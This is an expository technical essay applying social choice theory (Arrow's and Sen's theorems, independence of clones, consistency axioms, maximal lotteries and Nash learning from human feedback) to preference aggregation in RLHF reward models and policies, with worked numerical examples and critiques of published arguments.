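Arrow's theorem shows that if a rule always returns a transitive ranking of three or more alternatives, respects unanimity and satisfies IIA, it must be a dictatorship. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies the theorem to RLHF and concludes that "there is no unique voting protocol to universally align AI systems".

Arrow's theorem applies to reward models. Rewards are numbers, so the ranking they produce is always transitive. When each response has its own score, BT training also respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. It must therefore violate IIA, as the colour example confirms.

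Mishra's conclusion is harder to derive. The theorem shows that no rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, but one of the rules that meet most of them could still be clearly the best. Mishra illustrates the difficulty with a group in which 30% rank three outputs a, b, c, 45% rank them b, c, a, and 25% rank them c, a, b. He reports that plurality selects a and majority rule selects b. But plurality selects b, which has the most first-place votes. Output a wins under instant runoff, which eliminates c and transfers its votes to a. Majority rule selects no winner, because majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a.

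The example still shows that the choice of voting rule matters. Mishra recommends that developers state their rule in the model card, a document describing the model. This is good advice whether or not Arrow's theorem applies.

One of three ways around Arrow's theorem is available if annotators' preferences don't take every possible form. Suppose responses differ only in length, and each annotator has an ideal length and likes a response less the further it is from that ideal. With an odd number of such annotators, majority preferences never form a cycle, so majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions. Assuming that preferences are linear in the responses' features does not generally help, because with two features and three responses that don't lie on a line, all six rankings are possible and the theorem applies in full.

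Another way out is to collect more than rankings. If a developer knew every annotator's reward on a common scale, the ranking by average reward would be transitive, respect unanimity and have no dictator. The difference in average reward between a and b would depend only on people's rewards for a and b. But anonymous comparisons do not reveal this average.

The last option is to weaken IIA, as Maskin does in his defence of Borda. His modified condition lets the collective order of a and b also depend on how many alternatives each voter ranks between them, so that strength of preference can count. Borda satisfies this condition. The defence is reasonable if the alternatives in between are meaningfully different. But if a developer adds nine paraphrases of green, the two red supporters rank ten responses between red and blue, and Borda counts this as a much stronger preference for red over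 blue.

### Rights over private matters

Mishra also applies a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen that does not use IIA. Suppose two people each have the right to decide between one pair of alternatives that differ only in something private to that person. Sen proved that, for some preferences, these rights conflict with the rule that if everyone prefers one alternative to another, the group ranking must too.

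In Mishra's example, two annotators judge three statements about a political party: (1) it is fascist, (2) it is not fascist, (3) its agenda is complicated. Annotator A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and annotator B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting individual preferences requires ranking 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and that this leads to an inconsistency. But the ranking 2, 3, 1 satisfies both requirements, so they are consistent. The preference for 3 over 1 is also the only one the annotators share.

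A real conflict arises if B ranks the statements 1, 2, 3 instead. If A may decide between 1 and 3 and B may decide between 2 and 3, A's preference rules out 1 and B's rules out 3. Both prefer 1 to 2, so unanimity rules out 2, and no statement is left.

Mishra infers from Sen's theorem that any agent built with RLHF "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension". But the theorem only guarantees a conflict for some combinations of preferences, so it doesn't show that every model is misaligned with every user. The conflict also requires people to care about each other's private matters. If users care only about their own answers, a model that adapts to each user can respect all their private preferences without violating unanimity.

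### Clones in elections

A developer may learn something about how strongly people feel from adding a different response, but learns nothing new from adding a copy of an existing one. Nicolaus Tideman's independence of clones, introduced in 1987, is therefore easier to defend than IIA. Two candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. Under this axiom, removing one clone must not change whether any other candidate wins, and the remaining clone must win exactly when one of the two won before. Plurality voting violates the axiom because similar candidates split their supporters' votes. Borda also violates it, but instant runoff and ranked pairs satisfy it.

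By this definition, red and green in the colour example are clones, because all five voters rank them next to each other. The axiom therefore requires blue to win with or without green, and BT training violates it. But everyone prefers red to green, so green is not really a copy of red. Whether two colours are adjacent in a ranking also depends on what else is on the list. If we added a colour that voters ranked between red and green, the two would no longer be clones.

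Adjacency is even less useful for text. Annotators who judge pairs don't report which responses they would rank next to each other. Even if they did, somebody would probably rank a third version between any two paraphrases. The same happens in large elections. Delemazure found no perfect clones in 1,070 sets of ballots from Scottish local elections, although parties often ran several candidates.

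One could relax the definition by allowing a small share of voters to rank the two candidates apart. Delemazure proves that no rule that follows the majority between two candidates can satisfy the resulting axiom, however small the share. Suppose 50 voters rank three candidates a, b, c, another 50 rank them c, b, a, and one ranks them a, c, b. Then b and c are perfect clones, and a and b are clones for all but one of the 101 voters. Each possible winner leads to a contradiction:

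- If a wins, b should win once a withdraws, but c beats b by 51 to 50.
- If b wins, c should win once b withdraws, but a beats c by 51 to 50.
- If c wins, b should win once c withdraws, but a beats b by 51 to 50.

A weaker axiom requires only that at least one of the two near-clones can be removed without changing the result. With four or more candidates, instant runoff and ranked pairs can fail even this. Rules that elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one satisfy the axiom in those cases.

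BT training follows the majority when there are only two responses, so the impossibility also applies to its top-ranked response. On the 101 ballots, however, its three rewards lie within 0.03 points of one another, and removing any response changes the gap between the other two by less than 0.03. When a narrow majority shifts, the winner has to change abruptly but scores can change gradually, so only a requirement about scores can allow for near-copies in this way.

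### Near-copies in preference data

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proposes such a requirement. It represents each response as a vector, such as a text embedding, and measures similarity by the distance between vectors. Near-copies are common in RLHF because a language model generates the responses. As Halpern and colleagues explain, its output often clusters around a few answers, in versions that differ in wording, order or length. The number of versions of an answer in the data depends on sampling and filtering as well as on what people want.

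Let M be the set of responses in the data and r_M the rewards learned from it. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every M and every δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 with the following property. Whenever a developer adds a response x′ within ε of some x in M,

|r_{M∪{x′}}(x) − r_{M∪{x′}}(x′)| ≤ δ, and

|r_{M∪{x′}}(z) − r_M(z)| ≤ δ for every z in M.

Adding a near-copy of a response must leave every other reward almost unchanged, and the near-copy must get almost the same reward as the original. The datasets with and without the near-copy must both reflect the population's true preference shares, because with limited data, extra comparisons of a near-copy could legitimately improve the estimates.

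The axiom covers the whole reward function because the policy depends on every score. If no reward changes by more than δ, the odds between two existing responses change by a factor of at most exp(2βδ). At β = 10, this factor is 1.22 for δ = 0.01 but 7.4 for δ = 0.1, so strong optimisation needs a much smaller δ.

Standard BT training fails the axiom even with an exact copy. In the proof by Procaccia and colleagues, 40% of annotators rank three responses a, b, c, 30% rank them c, a, b, and 30% rank them b, c, a. Each step down a ranking lowers the reward by ln 10, or about 2.3 points, and annotators choose with BT noise. The table gives each response's win rates added up over all responses, with half a win against itself:

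| Response | Total without the copy | Total with a copy of c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 1.41 | 1.91 |
| copy of c | – | 1.91 |

Response b beats c 64% of the time, but a beats c only 45% of the time, so adding a second copy of c helps b more than a. Without a penalty on large scores, a leads b by 0.12 points before the copy is added and trails by 0.10 afterwards.

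A developer can merge exact copies of a response before training. Merging all responses within some distance of each other does not solve the problem for near-copies, because two responses just beyond the cut-off would still count separately.

Copying also allows manipulation even when every annotator is honest. Someone who can add responses to the dataset can promote b by submitting paraphrases of c. Public leaderboards that rank language models with BT scores have the same weakness. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, point out that companies can easily crowd a leaderboard with minor variants of one model.

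### Weighting responses by uniqueness

Procaccia and colleagues correct for near-copies by giving each response y a weight w(y). To find the weights, the developer first chooses a space S of possible responses. Then w(y) is the share of S that lies closer to y than to any other response in the data. The weighted loss is

L_w(r) = −Σ w(y) w(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²,

where the first sum runs over pairs of responses and the second over single responses.

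Suppose responses differ only in length, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the data contain a short answer at 0.2 and a long one at 0.8. The halfway point is 0.5, so each has a weight of 0.5. The developer then adds a near-copy of the long answer at 0.82. The halfway point between the two long answers is 0.81, which gives these weights:

| Response | Position | Part of the scale nearest to it | Weight |
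|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.20 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Long answer | 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Near-copy | 0.82 | 0.81 to 1 | 0.19 |

The two long answers together have the weight of 0.5 that the original long answer had alone. Without weights, long answers would have gone from half to two thirds of the responses.

The weighted loss ranks responses by a weighted Borda score, which is the chance of beating a response drawn with probabilities w. In the three-response example, suppose a, b and c start with equal weights, and c and its copy then share c's weight of one third. The scores of a, b and c stay at 0.53, 0.50 and 0.47, so a stays ahead.

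Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is robust to approximate clones if every annotator's reward changes gradually with distance, meaning that two responses at distance t differ in reward by at most Kt for some constant K. Adding a near-copy at distance ε from an existing response then changes any reward by at most a constant times √ε, so halving this limit requires a near-copy four times closer.

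The weighted reward is also meant to compare each response with all of S, rather than with the developer's sample. The weighted loss approximates training on every response in S by replacing each missing response with the nearest one in the data. If the data already cover S evenly, both losses give the same rewards.

### An experiment with descriptions of Paris

Procaccia and colleagues tested both losses on answers to one prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions, each focused on food, art or romance. It also played the annotators, instructed to act as three types of visitor with the same pattern of preferences as in the proof. Romance corresponds to a, art to b and food to c.

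Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. The first covered the three topics, and the second added "restaurants" as a fourth, which raised the expected share of food-related descriptions from a third to a half. The researchers trained small neural networks on the text embeddings and averaged the results of 20 runs. With the standard loss, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art in the second, as the Borda calculation predicts. With the weighted loss, the averages stayed about the same.

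This confirms that the failure can occur in a neural network that sees each response only once, even though the theory assumes many comparisons of every pair. It is weak evidence of how often the problem arises, because the researchers chose the preferences and the extra topic to produce it. They acknowledge this and note that answers to a plain request to describe Paris might not fall into such distinct groups.

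The choice of S is also questionable. To estimate the weights, the researchers drew 100,000 random points from a unit cube in the 1,500-dimensional space of text vectors. A random point there is typically at least 11 units from the origin, while vectors for real answers lie within about one unit of it, so almost all of S is far from anything a model would write. The researchers concede that the cube may include many unreasonable answers. They repeated the test with a space closer to the observed vectors, and romance again came first in both datasets.

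### What counts as close

As Halpern and colleagues note, the guarantee depends on the embedding, the distance measure and the space S. In the length example, if the developer lets the scale run to 2 instead of 1, the short answer's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.25 and the two long answers' combined weight rises to 0.75, although neither the responses nor anyone's preferences have changed. The weights stop near-copies from distorting the result, but the developer still has to decide how much each kind of answer should count.

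An embedding can also put responses close together that people judge very differently. "You can take this medicine with alcohol" and "You can't take this medicine with alcohol" share nearly all their words, but one is dangerous. If their vectors are close, annotators' rewards change sharply over a short distance, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. An embedding can also make the opposite error and put two paraphrases far apart, so both keep a large weight. A developer could check for the first error by looking for nearby pairs where annotators strongly prefer one response.

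### Copies and lotteries

Maximal lotteries are the distributions over responses that no other distribution beats on average. They handle exact copies without any measure of distance. If the developer adds an exact copy of B to the 23-ballot example, the two versions split B's probability of 7/11, and the probabilities of A and C don't change.

Near-copies can still change the lottery completely. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer a to b, so the lottery always picks a. The developer then adds b′, a slightly better version of b. If 50.1% prefer b′ to a and a narrow majority prefer b′ to b, the lottery now always picks b′. No matter how similar two responses must be to count as near-copies, this can happen if a's lead over b is small enough.

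An example from Khalaf and colleagues shows the same sensitivity when the mix of users changes. English-speaking users prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish-speaking users agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1. Within each language group, every majority is 80 to 20. If 51% of the users speak English, model 1 beats both other models and gets all the probability. At 49%, the majority preferences form a cycle, and the lottery gives 49.5% to model 1, 1% to model 2 and 49.5% to model 3.

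Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which maximise the worst expected margin over a range of possible populations. They prove that adding variants of a model does not change the probabilities of the other models if no variant does better than the original against any opponent. The result covers outdated versions and inferior copies, but not b′, which does better than b against a.

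## Axioms with margins for unseen responses and unseen voters

Robustness to near-copies allows small changes in the rewards, which an axiom about winners cannot do. Dai and Fleisig added a similar tolerance to their versions of unanimity, Condorcet consistency and consistency, and extended all three axioms to unlabelled responses and unsurveyed voters.

### The three definitions

In their model, an alternative a is a prompt together with a response, written as a vector of d features. Voter i has a weight vector θ_i and values a at ⟨θ_i, a⟩. The voters come from a population V. The rule f gives every alternative a score, and f_V′ is the same rule applied only to a group V′ of voters. Each axiom requires f(a) − f(a′) > ε for every pair of alternatives that meets its condition:

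- ε-unanimity: ⟨θ_i, a − a′⟩ > ε for all voters i in V.
- ε-Condorcet consistency: E[⟨θ_i, a − a′⟩] > ε, where E is the average over V.
- ε-consistency: f_V′(a) − f_V′(a′) > ε for any sufficiently large subset V′ of V.

Classical unanimity covers the ballots and candidates of one election. In the new version, "all voters" includes people outside the labelling pool, either alternative may be missing from the training data, and a preference counts only if it exceeds ε. The classical Condorcet criterion applies only to a candidate who beats all the others, but the new axiom applies to every pair, even if the winner of that pair loses to a third response. Classical consistency says that if separate groups of voters choose the same winner, the combined group must choose it too. The new version compares the scores of two alternatives.

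### What a margin demands

Dai and Fleisig introduce the margin ε because very small preferences may matter less than larger ones. In the condition, ε has the intended effect. With ε = 0.1, for example, f may reverse a preference of 0.05 points that everyone shares. But ε also appears in the conclusion, where it makes the axiom harder to satisfy.

Suppose a and b are neutral answers, with a clearer than b, and c is a partisan answer. Half the annotators value a, b and c at 1, 0 and 10, and the other half value them at 1, 0 and −10. Their choices have Bradley-Terry (BT) noise, and the developer has unlimited comparisons of every pair. Everyone prefers a to b by one point, but the BT fit scores a only 0.63 points above b. This is because the annotators split evenly between a and c and between b and c, which pulls all three scores together. BT training therefore satisfies ordinary unanimity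 here but violates ε-unanimity at ε = 0.9.

Doubling every reward would fix the violation by widening the gap to 1.26. The axiom sets a minimum gap but no maximum, so on a finite list of responses, any reward that orders them correctly can pass if the developer multiplies it by a large enough number. Scaling up the reward also makes the trained policy more extreme, exactly as weakening the penalty for moving away from the base model would.

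*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* keeps every weight between −1 and 1 to rule this out. It then defines κ, the best attainable margin, as the largest gap that such a reward can guarantee on every pair it must order. If three responses have feature values of 0, 1 and 1.2 and everyone prefers higher values, κ is 0.2. No linear reward within these bounds can provide a margin of 0.5, even though one can order all three responses correctly.

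The scale of the voters' own rewards is a harder problem, because comparisons determine it only under an assumption about noise. In the framework of Noothigattu and colleagues, the reward gap that exactly fits a pair is F⁻¹ of the winning share, where F is the assumed function from gaps to choice probabilities. If one person picks a over a′ in 75% of repeated comparisons, the gap is 1.10 under the BT model and 0.67 under Thurstone-Mosteller. At ε = 1, these answers meet the condition under only one of the two models. If an annotator always picks a, the comparisons show only that the gap is positive. Even if the noise model is right, the gap reflects how consistently someone chooses, so a careful person with a mild preference can look the same as a careless person with a strong one.

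Margins therefore require knowing the size of the utility gap between two alternatives as well as their order. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) uses separate error measures for predicting which alternative has the higher true utility and for estimating the utilities themselves. Classical axioms need only the correct order. When the alternatives answer different prompts, the gap also depends on constants that comparisons within a prompt never determine.

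For linear rewards, ε-unanimity has an exact condition when there are finitely many voters, they agree on at least one direction, and differences between alternatives can take any value. As explained earlier, a reward respects unanimous preferences in every direction if its weights are a sum of the voters' weights with no negative coefficients and at least one positive one. With a positive margin, those coefficients must also add up to at least one. A reward that shrinks everyone's preferences towards zero therefore fails, even if it orders every pair correctly.

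In a large population, the axiom may require nothing. If voters' weights follow a normal distribution that varies in every direction, then for any two alternatives with different features, some voters prefer the first and some the second. Voters are not unanimous about any such pair, so every f satisfies the axiom.

### A mean in place of a majority

Dai and Fleisig write that the expectation in their second axiom "captures the idea of majority preference". It does if all preferences are equally strong, or if their strengths are spread symmetrically around the mean. Otherwise it can go against the majority. Suppose two voters prefer a to a′ by 1 point each, and a third prefers a′ by 3. The gaps are +1, +1 and −3, so their mean is −1/3. At ε = 0, the axiom requires f to put a′ above a, even though two of the three voters prefer a.

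If the third voter's weights were a third as large, the gaps would be +1, +1 and −1, and the majority's preferred response would rank higher under the axiom. When voters choose without noise, they give the same answers to every comparison in both cases. A developer with only those answers could not tell which response should rank higher under the axiom.

A literal majority version would require f(a) − f(a′) to exceed ε whenever more than half the voters have a gap above ε. No reward function can satisfy this on every profile, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Mean gaps cannot form a cycle, because the mean gap between a and c is the sum of the mean gaps between a and b and between b and c. Using the mean therefore makes the axiom possible to satisfy, but the axiom then depends on how much people prefer a response rather than how many prefer it.

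The averaged linear reward satisfies the axiom by construction. Let θ̄ be the mean of the voters' weights and f(a) = ⟨θ̄, a⟩. Then

f(a) − f(a′) = ⟨θ̄, a − a′⟩ = E[⟨θ_i, a − a′⟩],

so the condition and the conclusion are the same inequality. This reward also satisfies ε-unanimity, because the mean of numbers that all exceed ε exceeds ε.

If differences between alternatives can take any value, the averaged reward is nearly the only linear reward that satisfies the second axiom. If f uses weights θ that are not a multiple of θ̄, some change in the features leaves the average voter indifferent but lowers f. Making a large enough change of this kind to a keeps the average gap above ε but makes f(a) lower than f(a′). For ε > 0, only θ̄ and larger multiples of it satisfy the axiom.

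The second axiom therefore requires ranking by average utility. That is a respectable standard, and it would protect the low-income students in the earlier example, because information about grants matters far more to them than it annoys anyone else. But despite its name, it is not a Condorcet axiom, and it does not guarantee the protection for majorities that a developer might expect.

### When separate groups agree

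The third axiom is empty as written. If "any sufficiently large subset" means every such subset, it includes V itself, since no subset of V is larger. The condition then already contains the conclusion, f_V(a) − f_V(a′) > ε, so every rule satisfies the axiom, including one that assigns scores at random.

Reading "any" as "some" makes the axiom too strong. Suppose five voters prefer a by 1 point, five prefer a′ by 1 point, and a group of nine counts as sufficiently large. Under the averaged reward, the nine voters left after removing one supporter of a′ favour a, and the nine left after removing one supporter of a favour a′. At ε = 0, the axiom would then require all ten together to score a above a′ and also a′ above a.

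A better version follows the classical one. If V is split into two disjoint groups, V₁ and V₂, and f_V₁ and f_V₂ both put a more than ε above a′, then f_V must do so too. This version needs no minimum size, and the averaged reward satisfies it because its gap for V is a weighted average of its gaps for the two groups. BT training violates it at ε = 0.9 in the example with the partisan answer, where fitting each half of the annotators separately gives a gap of 1 between a and b, but fitting them together gives a gap of 0.63.

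Comparing gaps makes sense when the output is a score. *Reinforcement*, which is closely related to consistency, applies only when two groups produce the same outcome. *Settling the Score* (2023) uses it for rules that combine voters' score vectors. Two groups of annotators will almost never produce exactly the same real-valued rewards, so such a requirement would rarely apply to a reward model. Dai and Fleisig's version, once repaired, applies whenever both groups clearly favour the same response.

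Consistency has been central to voting theory because it nearly determines the rule. John Smith (1973) and Peyton Young (1975) proved that the only rules satisfying consistency and some milder conditions are the positional scoring rules, which award fixed points for each place on a ballot. *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (2017) states the version for rankings, where the milder conditions are symmetry between voters and between candidates, and continuity, which means roughly that enough copies of one electorate outweigh any fixed group of extra voters. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) lists the axioms that single out Borda, which include neutrality, consistency, agreement with the ballot when there is only one voter, and a complete tie when all pairwise margins are zero.

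These theorems assume that voters can submit any ranking. When preferences are single-peaked, like those of the annotators who each had an ideal length, the Smith-Young axioms also allow other rules, such as Duncan Black's median-voter rule (*Voting with Partial Orders*, 2024). Linear voters' rankings are restricted too, so the characterisation may not carry over to linear social choice.

### Two kinds of separability

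Papers on learning from comparisons usually call consistency "separability", but they use the word for two different requirements. Noothigattu and colleagues require that whenever two datasets both put a above c, the combined dataset does too. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* requires only that when two datasets produce the same complete ranking, the combined dataset produces it too. *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (2016) explains that the pairwise requirement is much stronger, and that the Kemeny rule satisfies only the weaker one.

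Noothigattu and colleagues prove that fitting any of a broad class of random utility models, including BT, violates the pairwise version on some data. In their example, *a* beats *c* by 6 to 4 in both datasets. *c* also beats *b* by 100 to 1 in the first dataset, and *b* beats *a* by 100 to 1 in the second. BT scores *a* above *c* by 0.41 points in each dataset, but it scores *c* above *a* by 3.90 points in the combined data, which has both of the 100-to-1 results and so places *c* far above *b* and *b* far above *a*.

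They call this behaviour "perfectly sensible", and in this example they are right. Neither dataset alone contains the chain from c through b to a, so their agreement is based on ten comparisons each. The combined fit also uses the chain.

Unequal comparison counts cause the BT violation. If each dataset compares every pair equally often, BT ranks responses by total wins. A response with more wins than another in both datasets also has more in the combined data, so BT satisfies the pairwise version. Noothigattu and colleagues found that Thurstone-Mosteller can violate it even with equal counts. With three alternatives, it failed on about 1.5% of randomly generated pairs of datasets, and the failure rate rose with the number of alternatives. RLHF datasets rarely have equal counts, so a developer who merges batches from two suppliers can't be sure that a preference found in both will hold in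 the merged data.

With majority-vote labels, BT ranks by Copeland score and fails even the weaker version. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* gives an example with one group of five voters and another of three, whose Copeland rankings of seven candidates are identical, with a first and b second. In the larger group, b beats a by 4 to 1, but a beats more candidates overall. When the groups merge, b still beats a and now beats every other candidate too, so b comes first. The ranking changes because Copeland ignores the size of each majority within a group, but those sizes affect who wins each pair once the votes are combined.

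The choice of version therefore affects which other axioms a developer can satisfy. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that no positional scoring rule satisfies pairwise majority consistency (PMC), so the pairwise version tends to rule out PMC. The weaker version is compatible with PMC, since the Kemeny rule satisfies both. Dai and Fleisig's three axioms avoid the conflict, since the averaged reward satisfies all of them, but only because the second axiom does not protect majorities.

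### What a sample of voters can show

A sample cannot prove that a preference is unanimous, or that it is slightly above ε rather than slightly below it. Election researchers handle near-ties by assuming a margin of victory, which is a minimum number of votes that would have to change to change the winner. *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections* (2015) studies how many random ballots are needed to identify the winner with high probability under this assumption.

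The answer varies greatly between rules. For any rule that depends only on the share of voters casting each ballot, *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) gives an upper bound of

(9 (m!)² / 2γ²) ln(2 m!/δ)

ballots, where m is the number of candidates, γ the margin as a share of the votes, and δ the chance of error. With γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1.8 million ballots for four candidates and about 10¹⁵ for nine. For plurality, the necessary number doesn't depend on the number of candidates or voters at all.

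Checking pairwise majorities also takes fairly few annotators per pair. If 55% of a population prefers a to a′, then by Hoeffding's inequality, 600 randomly chosen annotators are enough to identify the majority with 95% confidence. Identifying the majority correctly in all of a million such pairs, with the same overall confidence, takes about 3,400 annotators per pair. The number per pair therefore grows slowly with the number of pairs, though the total still comes to billions of labels.

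Averages are less predictable from a sample. Suppose 999 people in 1,000 prefer a by 1 point and the other person prefers a′ by 2,000 points. On average, people prefer a′ by about 1 point, but a random sample of 500 people has a 61% chance of missing everyone who holds the strong preference. Without a limit on how strongly people can feel, no sample size is sufficient for every population. Testing Dai and Fleisig's second axiom therefore requires such a limit, and setting it means deciding how much one person may count.

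Sampling also affects rules that enforce unanimity directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* simulated the six-response example, in which everyone prefers c′ to c, with between 5 and 2,000 comparisons per pair. Leximax Copeland subject to PO respected that preference in every run. But if a population splits two to one, five random annotators all agree 14% of the time, and the rule may then enforce a preference that the population does not unanimously hold. Respecting the axiom also did not help the worse-off group in the simulation, whose utility from the top-ranked response approached −2 under both leximax Copeland and BT.

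### What a sample of prompts can show

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) covers voters and prompts together. Its model has a population of individuals and a distribution over issues, of which there may be infinitely many. A mechanism receives a finite set S of randomly drawn individual-issue pairs, each with that individual's preference on that issue. It then selects a collective preference on every issue, and the combination of these preferences must belong to a limited set C. In RLHF, an issue could be a pair of responses to a prompt, and C could be the set of orderings that a reward model can produce.

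When each issue has two options, the main theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every member of C agrees with the sample about as often as with the population, to within an error t, if

|S| ≥ (c/t²) · VC(C) · (log VC(C) + log(1/t) + log(1/δ)).

Here c is an unspecified constant, and VC(C) is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexibly C can fit arbitrary data. The member of C that agrees most with the sample then has a population agreement within 2t of the best possible. For linear rewards, the dimension equals the number of features. With 768 features and t = δ = 0.05, the bound is about 3.9 million comparisons times c, and halving t more than quadruples it.

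This bound concerns average agreement, whereas an axiom applies to every pair. If, for example, questions about a rare illness make up 2% of the prompt distribution, a reward can reverse a unanimous preference on all of them and lose only two percentage points of agreement.

Qiu therefore also defines a probabilistic Pareto axiom. Take two members of C that differ on only one issue, on which the whole population agrees. The probability that the mechanism chooses the one that contradicts the population must fall exponentially as the sample grows. (The published formula omits the minus sign in the exponent.) A mechanism that chooses the member of C that agrees most with the sample satisfies this axiom, because a single sampled opinion on that issue decides between the two. But the sample can miss a rare issue entirely. If the issue has a one-in-a-million chance of coming up in each sampled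 opinion, a million opinions miss it 37% of the time, and three million miss it 5% of the time.

The restriction to members of C that differ on one issue is necessary because C may not contain every combination of positions. People may be unanimous on two issues even though no member of C agrees with them on both. For linear rewards over a continuous space of responses, however, any two rewards with different directions disagree about infinitely many pairs of responses. No two members of C therefore differ on just one pair, so the restriction leaves nothing to test.

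Larger samples don't remove conflicts between axioms either. Qiu proves a version of Arrow's theorem for issues with three or more options and no limits on C. In this setting, no mechanism satisfies all three of the probabilistic Pareto axiom, a probabilistic form of independence, and the requirement that it settle on one order of two options unless the population is evenly split between them.

A developer can still estimate how often a reward model violates an axiom. If 300 randomly chosen pairs meet the axiom's condition and the model handles all of them correctly, the violation rate among such pairs is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This bound is weaker than the axiom, which allows no violations, and it holds only for prompts and responses from the same distribution as the test pairs.

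It also holds only for the voters in the test. Qiu's theorem assumes that each comparison comes from a new random draw of a person and an issue, but RLHF datasets often contain thousands of comparisons from each of a few annotators. Even if InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors had been a random sample of a public split 60 to 40 on a question, there would be a 13% chance that at least half of them held the minority view. Asking the same 40 people about more prompts would not reduce that chance.

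## Axioms for the policy instead of the reward

A reward can satisfy an axiom even if the policy trained on that reward violates it, because the policy also depends on the base model and on how hard the developer optimises.

### How a policy can lose an axiom

Suppose everyone prefers response *a* to response *b*, and the reward satisfies unanimity by scoring *a* one point above *b*. But the base model answers *b* 90% of the time. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of *a* by about 2.7, which raises *a* to only 23% of the answers, so most users still get the response that nobody prefers. *a* becomes the more common answer only when β exceeds 2.2.

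Strong optimisation causes the opposite problem, a kind of preference collapse in which the policy almost always gives the answer with a slightly higher score. If 51% of people prefer a to b, the Bradley-Terry (BT) score for a is 0.04 points higher than for b, which fairly reflects a near-tie. But with a uniform base model, the policy's probability of answering a is 60% at β = 10 and 98% at β = 100.

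Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that this policy misrepresents a divided population and is unstable. If support for answer a rises from 49.9% to 50.1%, the reward gap between a and b changes by only 0.008 points, but a policy trained without a penalty for diverging from the base model switches from always answering b to always answering a. The reward therefore meets the requirement that small changes in opinion have small effects, but the policy does not.

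Axioms about whose preferences prevail should govern the policy, since that is what people receive. Reward axioms are still useful as tests, because a developer can check them before reinforcement learning starts and may train several models on the same reward. Policy axioms are also harder to apply to text. Any exact wording has a tiny probability, so "the model gives response a 60% of the time" is meaningful only once someone decides which wordings count as response a. Even unanimity has more than one version for policies. When everyone prefers one response to another, Kim and colleagues require only that the preferred response be at least as probable, whereas a stricter version would give the other response zero probability.

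### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery, as in the earlier examples, is a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. To state this exactly, let M(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. Then p is a maximal lottery if, for every other distribution q,

E[M(y, z)] ≥ 0, with y drawn from p and z drawn from q.

Suppose 20 people rank three responses as follows:

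| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 9 | a, b, c |
| 5 | b, c, a |
| 3 | c, a, b |
| 3 | c, b, a |

The majorities form a cycle. Response a beats b by 12 to 8, b beats c by 14 to 6, and c beats a by 11 to 9, so the margins are 4, 8 and 2 votes. In such a cycle, the lottery has to break even against each response:

- against a: 2p_c − 4p_b = 0
- against b: 4p_a − 8p_c = 0
- against c: 8p_b − 2p_a = 0

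The only probabilities that satisfy all three equations are 4/7 for a, 1/7 for b and 2/7 for c. A policy strongly optimised against a BT reward would instead output b nearly every time, because b wins the most comparisons in total.

### Nash learning from human feedback

With three responses, a developer can solve these equations directly. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a language model towards the same solution when the responses are too numerous to list. It looks for the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent π′,

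max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers a response from π to one from π′. For one prompt, a finite list of responses and no penalty for leaving the base model, Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery. Their proof also covers people who are indifferent between two responses, provided they then choose at random.

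In practice, the model usually plays against itself. In the variant that Maura-Rivero and colleagues used, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and each response's reward is the average share of people who prefer it to the others. Reinforcement learning updates the model using these rewards, and the process repeats. The method can represent a preference cycle because a response's reward depends on what the model currently writes.

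They trained Gemma 2 2B this way on the colour preferences from earlier sections. The model answered blue, the majority's favourite, almost every time, whether or not green was an option. When three equal groups had cyclic preferences, it gave each colour about a third of the time, while ordinary RLHF settled on green even though the preferences didn't favour it. The test was easy, because the algorithm looked up the preference shares in a table of three colours and the researchers filled a tenth of each training batch with evenly sampled colour words to help it. With real text, a second model would have to predict the shares for pairs that nobody has judged.

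Deployed versions also include a penalty, with weight τ, for diverging from the base model. If preferences split 60 to 40 between two responses and the base model is uniform, the equilibrium policy gives the majority's response with probability σ(0.1/τ), which is 73% at τ = 0.1 and above 99.9% at τ = 0.01.

### What the lottery guarantees and what it costs

Maximal lotteries satisfy several axioms that BT training fails, and some that both satisfy:

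- Condorcet consistency: a response that beats every other by majority gets all the probability.
- Clone consistency: exact copies share the original's probability, though near-copies can still upset the lottery.
- Participation: nobody gets a worse lottery by taking part than by staying away.
- Reinforcement: a lottery that is maximal for two separate groups is maximal for both together.

A Condorcet winner is unlikely to exist among all possible texts, so Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that each beat everything outside the group by majority. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, this might be a collection of good summaries, none of which beats all the rest. A maximal lottery only picks responses from the Smith set. This guarantee is useful if the set is small, but a long enough cycle can bring mediocre responses into it.

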